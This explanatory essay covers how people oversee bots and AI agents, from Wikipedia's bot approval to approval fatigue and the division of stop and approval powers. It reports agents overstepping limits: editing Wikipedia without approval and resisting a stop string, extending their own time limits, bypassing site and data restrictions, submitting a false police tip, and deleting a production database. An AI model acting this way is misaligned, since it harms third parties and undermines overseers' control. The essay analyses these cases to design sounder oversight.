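The two studies' figures are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. Tsvetkova and colleagues appear to have followed each pair of bots across all articles, while Geiger and Halfaker counted each article separately. Two bots that clean up after pages are renamed will eventually undo each other's work on many different articles. Added together, these edits look like a long conflict, even if neither bot ever returns to the same page.

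The two studies also cover different periods. About 41% of the reverts between bots in English articles took place in 2013, when Addbot and others cleared away the old links between languages. Geiger and Halfaker's percentages therefore partly reflect a clean-up that happened after the earlier study's data ended. But in that earlier study, Tsvetkova and colleagues found that most of the disagreement was between bots that maintained these links, and they expected it to have stopped once Wikidata took over. So routine maintenance is probably the better explanation for the earlier decade as well.

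Geiger and Halfaker had each volunteered on Wikipedia for more than ten years, and Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the site. They may have been inclined to defend its bots, but they also knew where to find out why one account had undone another's edit. Wikipedia's edit history records the reversal, but the reason is often found only in the edit summaries, discussions and approval requests.

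An observer who judged bots only by their reverts would have stopped Addbot partway through a job that dozens of people had agreed to. The observer could also miss a fault that two bots share, because those bots may never revert each other. A separate record of what each program had permission to do helps people interpret a log, whether it covers bots or AI agents that keep changing the same file.

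### AI-written articles and unapproved agents

English Wikipedia's first rules on AI-written text applied mainly to people who pasted in a chatbot's answers. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* reports that since August 2025 administrators can delete some AI-generated pages without the usual discussion. The rule, quoted in *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence*, applies to pages with signs that no reasonable person had checked them, such as references that don't exist or a chatbot's remarks to its user. A chatbot can write a bogus article in seconds, and without the rule several volunteers might spend hours discussing whether to delete it.

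Editors had also adopted a guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch. In March 2026 they replaced it with a broader one against using them to generate or rewrite article text. Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* explains that people may still use a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, as long as they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. Translation from other language editions is another exception. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the guideline, was worried about AI agents as well as people, because an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day".

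An agent had started doing so earlier that month. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes a new account that wrote several articles, mostly on AI-related subjects. On 6 March, volunteers who check new articles recognised the style as AI-generated. The account then posted that it was an AI agent built with Anthropic's model Claude and OpenClaw, a program that lets a model act by itself. According to Gizmodo, the agent wrote on its blog that its owner had told it to edit Wikipedia, but that it had chosen the articles and made the changes without human approval.

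An editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger a safety feature in Claude, and the agent stopped posting. Another editor blocked the account. Blocked accounts can usually still post on their own discussion page, so when the second editor later asked about the agent's purpose, it replied at length and named the person who supposedly ran it. This time the string didn't stop it. The agent posted a complaint about the editors' conduct, and they blocked it from that page too. It kept complaining on a blog outside Wikipedia.

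The string probably failed because the operator had altered the agent. One of the editors searched the public record of changes to the agent's code and found evidence that it had been altered between the two attempts. The block kept working because Wikipedia's own servers enforce it, whatever the operator does to the agent. A bot's stop button has the same weakness as the string, since it works only if the operator has programmed the bot to obey it. This is rarely a serious problem for approved bots, because their operators want to keep their approval and an administrator can still block the bot.

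Editors disagreed about whether the existing rules were enough. Some thought the rule against "bot-like editing", which applies to fast, careless edits by anyone, already covered AI agents. Others pointed out that an agent can edit as slowly as a person. But the bot policy forbids all automated editing without approval, whatever its speed, apart from limited testing and edits to the operator's own pages. TomWikiAssist clearly broke that rule, and the block was described as fair on the agent's own blog. Detection is the harder problem, because the approval process depends on operators coming forward, and an agent that edits at a normal pace under an ordinary username doesn't look like a bot.

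TomWikiAssist was fairly easy to catch because it had "Assist" in its name and readily admitted to being an agent. Administrators noticed a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, on 19 March. It made AI-generated edits to a range of articles through residential proxies, which disguise where a connection comes from, and ignored warnings until an administrator blocked it. These two cases can't show how many agents have gone unnoticed.

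It can also be hard to hold an operator responsible. The name TomWikiAssist gave could have been false, and Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing other users' identities. An approved bot avoids both problems because its operator is an editor with an account and a reputation to lose.

Large companies don't always come forward either. On 5 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation announced that it had found unapproved edits by agents it believed OpenAI operated. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that almost all were tests and none were on pages that general readers see. But some looked like attempts to use Wikipedia's citation tool to fetch data from other websites, according to Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*. Agents also tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool the foundation hosts, and their traffic may have contributed to a partial outage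 in May. The foundation found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

The bot policy allows a few test edits without approval if they stay on test pages, but it has no exception for using a citation tool to reach other websites. Approval normally concerns the changes a bot will make to pages, and this agent activity was a problem even where readers saw no change. Administrators can block an account that makes bad edits, but the foundation's technical staff are needed to investigate traffic or an attack on a separate tool. An agent that can use several services may therefore act where the people who supervise its edits have no authority.

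### Could an AI agent get approval?

A general-purpose agent would struggle to win approval even if its operator applied. The request must state precisely what the bot will do, but an instruction such as "improve articles about AI safety" leaves the agent to decide most of that. The policy also usually rules out unsupervised spelling corrections because they depend on context, so it can hardly allow unsupervised writing. Today's language models understand context far better than the bots that editors wrote that rule for, so the restriction on spelling corrections may be stricter than it needs to be. But the new guideline on AI-written text would still be an obstacle for an agent that writes articles.

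A trial would also reveal less about an agent. Once Addbot had removed 50 links correctly, there was good reason to expect it to remove the next one correctly, because it would follow the same steps. Fifty good edits to chemistry articles are much weaker evidence of how an agent will handle the biography of a living politician. The operator could also switch models after the trial, and it is unclear under the policy whether that would be a small adjustment or require a new request.

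The rules fit AI better when a person makes the final decision. The editor Tilman Bayer asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for errors in the article featured on Wikipedia's front page each day, and it flagged 56 possible errors in a month. If an editor checks each one and makes the correction by hand, the bot policy generally treats this as assisted editing, which doesn't need the group's approval.

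## Why does human review of AI agents fail at high volume?

The 56 possible errors that GPT-5 flagged on Wikipedia came to about two a day, but a coding agent can send a programmer 56 permission requests in a single morning. An editor has time to look up the facts for two cases a day, whereas the programmer will probably skim most of the requests. Software can spread the requests out or reduce their number, but it also matters at what stage a person reviews the agent's work.

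### Before, during and after the work

People can steer an agent before it starts, monitor it while it works, or audit what it did afterwards. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes these three kinds of review, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex carry out ordinary research tasks. The paper treats approving single actions as part of steering and monitoring, but approval deserves separate attention because the agent can't continue until somebody answers.

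Steering means setting limits and giving instructions. The laboratory's team argued over how detailed the instructions should be. A short prompt states the goal, the data and the desired output, so the agent has to supply the method and may choose a bad one. A long prompt adds intermediate steps and ready-made code, but the scientists have to do much of the thinking themselves to write it. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, and the long one cost more to run.

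Steering can't prevent a mistake that nobody foresaw, and it fails if the agent can bypass the limits. In 2024, Sakana AI tested a system for automating research and put a time limit on its experiments. When some experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

Monitoring works best when the observer knows a quick way to spot trouble. In one task, an agent had to work out from video when a fruit fly's legs were on the ground and when they were in the air. The lead researcher checked a plot of the two front legs, which a walking fly moves alternately. If the two lines didn't rise and fall in turn, something had gone wrong.

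That check takes seconds but misses a common indexing error. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that passes data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The lines still alternate and the plot still looks plausible. The team examined its agents' work after each run, not during it, so this example shows what an observer could look for but not how well people monitor agents live.

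Approval can stop a harmful action before it happens if the software holds the action and the reviewer recognises the danger. However, the reviewer usually sees one step at a time. In another of the laboratory's tasks, an agent had to compare how fast flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. If the agent had needed permission for every step, a scientist would have received requests to read a file, run a script and save a table. Each request would have looked harmless, and only someone who read the script closely would have noticed the mistake.

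The team found the problem by auditing how the agent had reached its answer. Checking only the answer would have missed it, because the chosen fly happened to move at about the group's average speed and the results fell within the accepted range.

Auditing comes too late to prevent harm, and the records can be very long. In an example Passi and Singh describe, researchers asked a system of five agents which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Reading an agent's own explanation of its work would be quicker, but Passi and Singh warn that such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

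The laboratory is probably a favourable setting for review, because its scientists were looking for agents' mistakes, knew the subject well and had time to investigate. An office worker who uses an agent to save time has less reason to read half an hour of messages.

### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from answering many requests for permission, most of them harmless. It can develop within a morning, whereas burnout is a lasting state. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. It doesn't depend on tiredness, so it can affect the first request of the day. For example, a well-rested programmer may let an agent delete a folder because they assume the agent has already checked its contents.

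Fatigue and undue trust call for different remedies. Fewer requests would help a tired reviewer but not one who trusts the agent too much. One remedy for undue trust is to hide the software's verdict until the reviewer has decided, but a request for approval has to show what the agent proposes to do.

Better agents could make both problems worse. When one request in five is harmful, reviewers are regularly reminded to look carefully, but when only one in a thousand is, they may go weeks without finding any. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects this to an irony of automation that the researcher Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets at handling its failures.

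Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that overseeing AI wears down the abilities needed to oversee it. Their position paper reviews other people's research and offers no new measurements. Passi co-wrote both this paper and the laboratory study, so the two aren't fully independent.

Much of the measured evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns activities other than reviewing AI agents. For example, early research found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. But writing an essay is very different from judging a command, and brain connectivity doesn't measure how many mistakes a person would miss.

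More direct evidence comes from research on experienced programmers who supervise coding agents. These programmers took shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, or assuming that code was correct because it had passed its tests. The research describes how people review, but doesn't measure how many harmful actions they let through, and the shortcuts may be reasonable most of the time. Mitchell and colleagues also cite complaints from individual programmers, one of whom called the work "stultifying". These complaints are believable but can't show how common the problem is.

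Users' approval rate alone would be a poor measure of fatigue. If 98% of requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive programmer approves 98%, while one who never reads them approves 100%. To tell the two apart, a company would need to know which requests were harmful and how many the programmer had already answered.

Reviewers may also improve with experience. Passi and Singh suggest that dealing with failures helps people learn where an agent is likely to go wrong. A programmer could therefore become a better reviewer over several months and still review worse at the end of the workday than at the start. Programmers can only learn this way from failures they notice, so they would learn less from a very reliable agent.

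### Can more review make an agent less safe?

Asking a human reviewer to approve more actions can increase the number of dangerous actions that get through, if the extra requests tire the reviewer enough. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, June 2026) explores this with a computer model of a coding agent, an automatic guard and a human reviewer.

The guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold go ahead without review, and the rest go to the reviewer. Lowering the threshold lets fewer dangerous actions through unseen, but the reviewer gets more requests and begins to approve dangerous actions by mistake. The safest threshold balances these two kinds of error.

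Turan assumes that the reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of requests, the reviewer's capacity. After that, each additional request lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through when the reviewer sees everything |
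|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan used the formula to simulate the reviewer instead of testing human reviewers. Turan labelled 125 possible actions by hand as safe, in need of approval or unacceptable, and had a language model score the less obvious ones. Turan says the result follows from assuming that reviewers tire in this way. If the simulated reviewer never tired, showing them every action would be safest, because they would catch all the dangerous ones.

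The percentages also depend on an unusual list of actions. Turan deliberately chose difficult cases, and 83 of the 125 were dangerous, meaning they needed approval or should not have happened at all. A company whose agents mostly read files and run tests should not conclude that people need to review 64% of its agents' actions.

Reviewers also disagreed about which actions were dangerous. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The most relaxed called 87 of the actions safe, and the most cautious called 45 safe. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.52, close to the 0.46 that Lucas's team found among Reddit moderators. The similarity may be a coincidence, since one figure comes from simulated reviewers and the other from people.

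The model is still useful because it shows how a guard's designer, by assuming that reviewers never tire, can choose the policy that tires them most. Turan treated letting an unacceptable action through as 50 times as bad as making an unnecessary request. When the calculation ignored fatigue, the best policy was to send almost everything to a person.

Somebody could also deliberately generate many requests to wear reviewers down. A sudden rise in requests may therefore be a safety problem, and the company should slow the agent down rather than expect reviewers to work faster.

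Turan proposes a study of real reviewers that would, to Turan's knowledge, produce the first measured fatigue curve for this kind of work. Too many requests probably make review worse, but nobody can yet say with confidence whether the decline starts at 25 requests or 250.

### An example with 1,000 actions

As an example with invented figures, suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a day, 20 of them harmful. A reviewer who receives *n* requests catches each harmful action among them with a probability of 0.9 × e^(−n/200). This probability is close to 90% with a handful of requests, but falls to 33% with 200 and 0.6% with 1,000.

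A reviewer who sees all 1,000 actions would catch 0.12 harmful actions a day (20 × 0.6%), or about one every eight days.

Now suppose that software picks out the riskiest 100 actions for review, including 15 of the 20 harmful ones. With 100 requests, the reviewer has about a 55% chance of catching each harmful one, so they stop about eight and approve the other seven. The remaining five go ahead without review. If two reviewers split the 100 requests, each handles 50 and catches 70% of the harmful ones, so together they stop about 10.5.

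These results depend heavily on how well an exhausted reviewer performs. In the formula, the reviewer's attention eventually falls almost to zero, while Turan's simulated reviewer always catches at least 20% of dangerous actions. The table shows how the example changes if attention has a minimum level.

| Harmful actions caught, out of 20 | No minimum | Minimum of 20% | Minimum of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
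| One reviewer sees all 1,000 actions | 0.1 | 4 | 10 |
| One reviewer sees the riskiest 100 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Two reviewers split the riskiest 100 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |

If an exhausted reviewer still catches more than 41% of harmful actions, one person does better by reviewing every action than by reviewing only the 100 riskiest. A company that limits review requests is therefore assuming that its exhausted reviewers would catch less than 41%.

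The result also depends on how well the software chooses which actions to send for review. If it chose 100 at random, they would include only two harmful ones on average, and the reviewer would catch about one. With no minimum level of attention, that is still better than reviewing everything. With a minimum of 20%, random selection is worse than a full review, and the chosen 100 would have to include at least eight harmful actions to do better. Before reducing the number of requests, a company should check how many harmful actions its software leaves out, for instance by having somebody review a random sample of the actions it doesn't select.

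The order of the requests matters too. Under the formula, the reviewer's attention is equally poor all day, even on the first request. If the formula is instead applied to the number of requests answered so far, attention declines as the day goes on. A reviewer who takes all 1,000 actions in random order then catches about 3.6 harmful ones, while one who reviews only the riskiest 100 catches about 10.6. A reviewer who starts with the riskiest 100 and then works through the rest catches about 11.2, because the extra requests don't reduce their attention to the riskiest ones.

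Auditors can arrange actions like this because the day's work is already over, but people who approve actions as they happen usually can't, because the agent is waiting for an answer and nobody knows what it will propose later. The argument for asking fewer questions is therefore stronger for approval than for auditing.

### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026, an AI model submitted a tip to the Philadelphia police saying that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One page was on a police website that collects tips, and the model filled in the form.

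The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, as CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports. By then, 81 days had passed. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them.

Most of the delay before the call to the police seems to have come from failing to notice the tip, not from reluctance to admit it. Ava Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic took more than two months to discover what had happened. If that is right, the call came less than three weeks after the discovery.

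The tip was one of several cases the company made public on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, getting around data restrictions, evading the limits of its tool for fetching webpages, and submitting a sensitive form. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world effects.

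Most of these cases involved what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Sakana's system similarly tried to extend its own time limit. An auditor who checks only whether an agent finished its task could count such a case as a success.

Anthropic had a process for reviewing its models' activity after the fact. It found the October cases in a review that had begun in July, according to Dmytro Sizov's Ukrainian article *Anthropic Cannot Reliably Control Its AI Agents* (2026). But the company had an enormous number of records to search, as its earlier investigation of more serious incidents shows.

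In that investigation, Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts (records of what Claude did during a task) from cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. It found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the scan missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and found a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

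Anthropic missed the fourth incident because it overlooked the relevant transcripts when it decided what to scan. Even a tireless reviewer of the original 141,000 transcripts would not have found it. When there are too many records to read, an audit depends on someone's guess about where the problems are.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them. A person working full time would need about 77 years to read those at one minute each, so Anthropic had Claude review them. The wider search found the same four incidents but no others as serious.

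An AI reviewer doesn't get bored, but it can share the weaknesses of the model it is checking. If Claude doesn't see a made-up form entry as a problem during a task, it may not see the problem when reading the transcript either. A search for break-ins could also miss a false tip, because anyone is allowed to fill in a form on a public website.

The tip did little damage because the website had already recorded it as spam. Anthropic's later review did nothing to limit the damage. If the tip had looked convincing, detectives could have spent weeks on it before Anthropic knew it existed. Auditing is a reasonable safeguard when an agent deletes a folder that has a backup, but a much weaker one when it sends a message to someone outside the company, who may act on it within the hour.

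Faster review would help with some of these cases. After earlier incidents, Anthropic built software that looks for attempts to escape a test environment or for unexpected internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the software blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a person. The person therefore sees only flagged cases, after the agent has stopped. But the software might not have caught the false tip, because the model's task was to use real webpages and its internet access was expected.

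Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that in October Anthropic also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects police websites from the tests even when reviewers are tired or slow. Doing the same for customers is much harder, because many of them want an agent to fill in forms on real websites.

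## How should authority over AI agents be divided?

Anthropic could cut off its models' web access, but a moderator has no such control over people, because a banned member can quickly open a new account. This and other differences between AI agents and forum members affect which lessons from moderation a company can use.

### Which lessons carry over

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. According to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), this caused a 30-hour outage. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports the founder's account that a single command deleted both, because the company's cloud provider let it wipe the backups too.

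Hardly anyone could have read, understood and stopped that command in nine seconds. Moderators usually have longer, since a rude comment does its harm over minutes or hours. An agent's speed therefore weakens the lesson that one attentive person on duty can deal with trouble as it arises, and strengthens the case for requiring approval before dangerous actions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, the person has been notified but has no control.

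Moderators can also tolerate many quick mistakes because they can restore a removed post. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that undoing an agent's work requires a safe earlier state, which may not exist. For example, nobody can unsend an email that a customer has read. Moderators' practice of acting first and reviewing later is a poor guide for such actions, and a second opinion beforehand is more valuable than it is for a forum post.

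A company's agents may all be copies of one model, so a mistake that one agent makes about temporary folders could recur in 200 places. The lesson that a change to an automatic rule needs more checking than a single decision therefore applies even more strongly to agents. Extra reviewers help less if they are also AI, because models trained on similar data probably share blind spots, and the same attack may fool them all. For this reason, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) considers review by a separate agent a weaker safeguard than review by a separate person. Agents that can approve one another's requests may in effect be approving their own, according to an analysis cited in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026).

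Most research on moderators is about volunteers, whereas the people who oversee AI agents are often employees. The findings about why volunteers quit may not apply to people who need the salary. But a manager can order an employee to approve something, so one person controlling everyone else's position is at least as dangerous as it was in r/Art.

Some overseers are also the agents' users. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adjusted how closely they watched their agents based on factors including risk, trust and time pressure. A programmer facing a deadline has a reason to find the agent trustworthy, much as a moderator ruling on their own post has a reason to approve it. This strengthens the case for asking somebody else to judge.

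Finally, a company can pause an agent, log its every command and limit what it can reach. Wrongly pausing an agent mostly delays work, whereas a wrongful ban hurts a person. Lessons about treating members fairly therefore matter less for agents, and the lesson that it should be easy to stop them matters more. Customers still need a way to complain about what an agent did to them.

However, restrictions on agents can lose their effect over time. In *From Emergence to Reversibility*, Han and Boyle (2026) imagine a delivery company whose agents need a fresh route for every trip. A supervisor can close a region by withholding its routes. Later the agents learn to save old routes and repair broken connections between themselves, and deliveries get faster. The next time the supervisor withholds the routes, vehicles keep entering the closed region, although every agent is acting within its role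 and nobody has switched the restriction off.

This is a thought experiment, but a simpler version can arise whenever agents start other agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) warns that stopping the first agent may leave the others running unseen. A company should therefore test its stop control by checking that the work has actually stopped, and repeat the test whenever its agents gain new abilities.

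### Lessons that others have drawn

Carozza and Nossel (2025) are members of the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta created to review its moderation. In *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media’s Tribulations*, they argue that chatbot users should be able to object to false or harmful answers, get a reply, and reach a human in cases of severe harm. They also want companies to consult outside experts whose independence is protected. As a warning, they recall that Elon Musk dissolved Twitter's existing advisory council two months after announcing a new moderation body.

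Carozza and Nossel's article is about what chatbots tell people, and a right to object afterwards would have done little for PocketOS. Their advice about outsiders applies better to agents. They have an obvious interest in recommending bodies like their own, but the Twitter example supports them, because a council that a company can dissolve at will can't restrain it much.

People who use agents don't necessarily agree on what they want from oversight. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) compared two subreddits during their first week of activity, from 30 January to 6 February 2026. r/openclaw is for people who run agents with the program OpenClaw, and r/moltbook is about Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and humans mostly watch. Shi and DiFranzo concluded that human control in r/openclaw meant limits on what an agent can do, such as permissions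 and ways to undo mistakes, while in r/moltbook it meant knowing whether to trust a post and who was responsible for it.

The statistics support only part of this. Software sorted 698 discussion threads into three topics, and the one labelled human control covered 55% of the threads in r/openclaw and 20% in r/moltbook. This shows that the communities talked about different subjects, but it doesn't show that they used the same phrase differently. A single analyst chose the labels and called the topic that covered 79% of r/moltbook's threads "reliability/execution risk", which fits poorly with the claim that this community was preoccupied with trust and identity.

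A manager who promises that humans will stay in control might mean that someone approves every payment, or only that someone takes the blame for a bad one. Saying who holds each power avoids this ambiguity.

### Why stopping should need fewer people

If a mistaken pause costs a company $200 in delayed work and a harmful action costs $100,000, pausing the agent is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above about 0.2%. One overseer's vague suspicion can justify a pause, but confidence that the chance of harm is below 0.2% requires much better evidence. This is a reason to let one person stop an agent but require more than one to approve a dangerous action.

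Han and Boyle propose much the same rule as a default to be debated. Restrictions agreed in advance would take effect immediately and be reviewed afterwards, while lifting them would need new evidence and independent approval. Their paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't test the rule. English Wikipedia is the closest thing to a long trial, since a bot there needs a group's approval to run but any administrator can block it.

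*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) turns the same idea into a voting formula. One reviewer with a veto can reject a change, and so can a set number of ordinary reviewers together. Approval requires a minimum number of votes in favour, and any other result goes to a higher authority. For example, if approval takes three votes and rejection takes two, a change with two votes in favour and one ordinary reviewer against goes to the higher authority.

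People, as well as software, should have the power to stop an agent. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an automatic kill switch works only if somebody has foreseen the event that should trigger it. A person can stop an agent because something looks odd.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, recommends that the people who design or run a system, never the agent, decide which actions need human approval. It suggests approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and by several agents and a person for actions with high stakes. Relying on agents alone for moderate stakes looks doubtful if they share a model.

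The law leaves much of this division of authority to each company. Under the EU's AI Act, the makers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can interrupt them, for example with a stop button. But Gardhouse and colleagues find that companies using these systems have no clear duty to put the makers' oversight measures into practice.

### Six overseers for 200 agents

Imagine a company with six overseers and 200 agents that answer customers, write code and pay suppliers. The agents carry out routine, reversible tasks under standing permissions, as *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends, and ask before doing anything riskier. A panel of three people from other departments decides what the agents may do and who may oversee them.

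In the table, "evidence" means that something similar has happened with real AI agents, though only in single incidents. "Analogy" means the support comes from online communities, and "argument" means it comes from reasoning alone.

| Power | Arrangement | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Setting rules | The outside panel must agree to wider permissions | Analogy: Wikipedia's approval of bots |
| Setting rules | Any overseer may narrow an agent's permissions | Argument |
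| Deciding single cases | Software holds irreversible actions until people answer | Evidence: the PocketOS deletion |
| Deciding single cases | Two overseers must approve an irreversible action, one any other request | Argument |
| Watching | Every overseer can read the logs, and none can alter them | Argument |
| Reversing | Any overseer may restore a backup, which agents cannot delete | Evidence: the PocketOS deletion |
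| Stopping | Any overseer may stop any agent | Analogy: administrators who block bots |
| Stopping | The stop control works from outside the agent | Evidence: Wikipedia's block on TomWikiAssist |
| Stopping | Two overseers must agree to restart an agent | Argument |
| Appointing and removing | Only the panel may appoint or remove overseers | Analogy: r/Art |

The company first has to decide which actions count as irreversible. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) offers a practical starting list of actions that need fresh approval: messages to outsiders, changes to permissions, payments, deletions and the release of new software. Requiring two people to approve every such action would overload six overseers, so the company might require two for payments above a certain sum and one for a routine reply to a customer.

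The two approvers should answer separately, and each should see what the action will do. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that a request show the exact effect and the remaining alternatives. For a deletion, the request might list the folder's contents and the date of the last backup.

When the panel considers widening an agent's permissions, it should ask how the agent has performed with the narrower ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes this as autonomy that agents earn through demonstrated reliability. But a good record at sorting invoices is weak evidence that an agent will pay them reliably, so the panel might first let it prepare payments without sending them.

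### Setting a limit on agents per overseer

Nobody has established how many agents one person can oversee. The number of agents is also a crude measure of workload, because one agent may read files all day without asking for anything while another asks 30 questions an hour. It is better to limit the number of reviews per person, then convert that limit into a number of agents.

Suppose the 200 agents make 200 requests a day, of which 40 are irreversible and need two approvals. That makes 240 reviews, or 40 for each of the six overseers. If one overseer is away, the other five have 48 each, and if two are away, the remaining four have 60.

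To find a safe load, the company could mix planted requests, including some that an overseer should refuse, with the real ones. The software would never carry out the planted requests. Each day it would randomly give each overseer about 20, 35, 50 or 65 reviews, including two harmful planted requests. Over 20 working days, this produces 240 harmful planted requests, about 60 at each load. That is enough data to reveal the drop if the overseers catch 90% at the lighter loads and 70% at the heaviest. It isn't enough to tell 90% from 85%, so the company should keep the test running.

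The planted requests may also make overseers more alert, because they make harmful requests more common. That is another reason to keep planting them after the limit is set. But they measure only how well people catch the kinds of mistakes that somebody thought to plant.

Reid and colleagues recommend planted errors along with simpler measures, such as how long requests wait, how long a reviewer spends on each, and how often reviewers override the system. The simpler measures are easier to collect but harder to interpret. A reviewer who spends four seconds on a request may be careless, or may have seen the same harmless request 100 times.

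If the tests support a limit of 50 reviews a day, each overseer can handle about 40 agents, since the average agent generates 1.2 reviews a day. Five overseers can then cover all 200 agents. With only four at work, the company has to pause 40 agents or find another trained overseer.

### How the design could fail

If an overseer falls asleep on a night shift, requests go unanswered. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), the software ends the operation or keeps it on hold when a request times out. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) applies the same principle when reviewers have no capacity, so a shortage of reviewers never leads to automatic approval. Under these rules, work is delayed while the overseer sleeps, but nothing is deleted without approval.

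However, the agents would keep doing routine work with nobody to stop them. The monitoring software therefore needs the power to pause an agent, and should call a second overseer if the first doesn't respond. An overseer can't approve an irreversible action alone, so a company that pays suppliers at midnight needs two people available then.

Protecting overseers from overload is harder, because the limit costs money when everyone is busy. A sales manager who wants all 200 agents running before a deadline may ask the team to raise its limit for a week, or to reclassify some irreversible actions as routine. Under the design, both changes count as wider permissions, so the panel has to agree, but this helps only if the panel's members don't work for the sales manager.

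Bias can make an overseer too lenient or too strict. Suppose two of the six overseers approve almost anything from the sales department. If one randomly chosen overseer decided each request, about a third of the department's requests would go to a lenient one. If two randomly chosen overseers had to approve each request, both would be lenient for only about one request in 15. Requiring two approvals helps much less if the whole team favours sales.

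A strict overseer is a bigger problem under this rule. An overseer who always refuses the marketing department's requests would be one of the two approvers in a third of cases, and could block all of those. The department therefore needs a single appeal to the panel, rather than the right to keep asking for new pairs of overseers, because it would eventually find two who said yes.

Random assignment also makes bias easier to detect than in a forum, where members choose which posts to report. If marketing makes a fifth of the requests, each overseer reviews about 160 from marketing in a month. If most overseers refuse eight of those and one refuses 24, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It is also unlikely that this overseer got harder cases, because the requests were assigned at random.

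A team head who wanted to remove everyone else would need the panel's help to repeat what happened in r/Art, because the head can write the rota and propose rules but cannot dismiss anyone.

The head might find a less direct way, such as resetting colleagues' passwords and approving actions in their names. Wu, Wang and Zhang, who work for a security company, argue in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) that two approvers are not independent if one party controls both. They also treat control over the records as separate from control over the action. People outside the head's team should therefore manage accounts and store the logs. Otherwise the head could approve a deletion twice and then erase the record of it.

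The design can't restrain the chief executive, who could dismiss the overseers and the panel on the same day. Reddit's moderators have the same problem, because Reddit can remove them. The company's board could require notice before any such dismissal and keep disputed agents paused in the meantime, but the board would have to be willing to enforce this.

### Objections to the design

Making agents easy to stop could waste a lot of their working time. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that effective oversight can undermine the main attraction of agents, which is that they work without people. But mistaken pauses may waste little time on average. If a company runs 200 agents for eight hours a day, and overseers wrongly pause ten of them for an hour each, it loses ten of 1,600 working hours, or about 0.6%.

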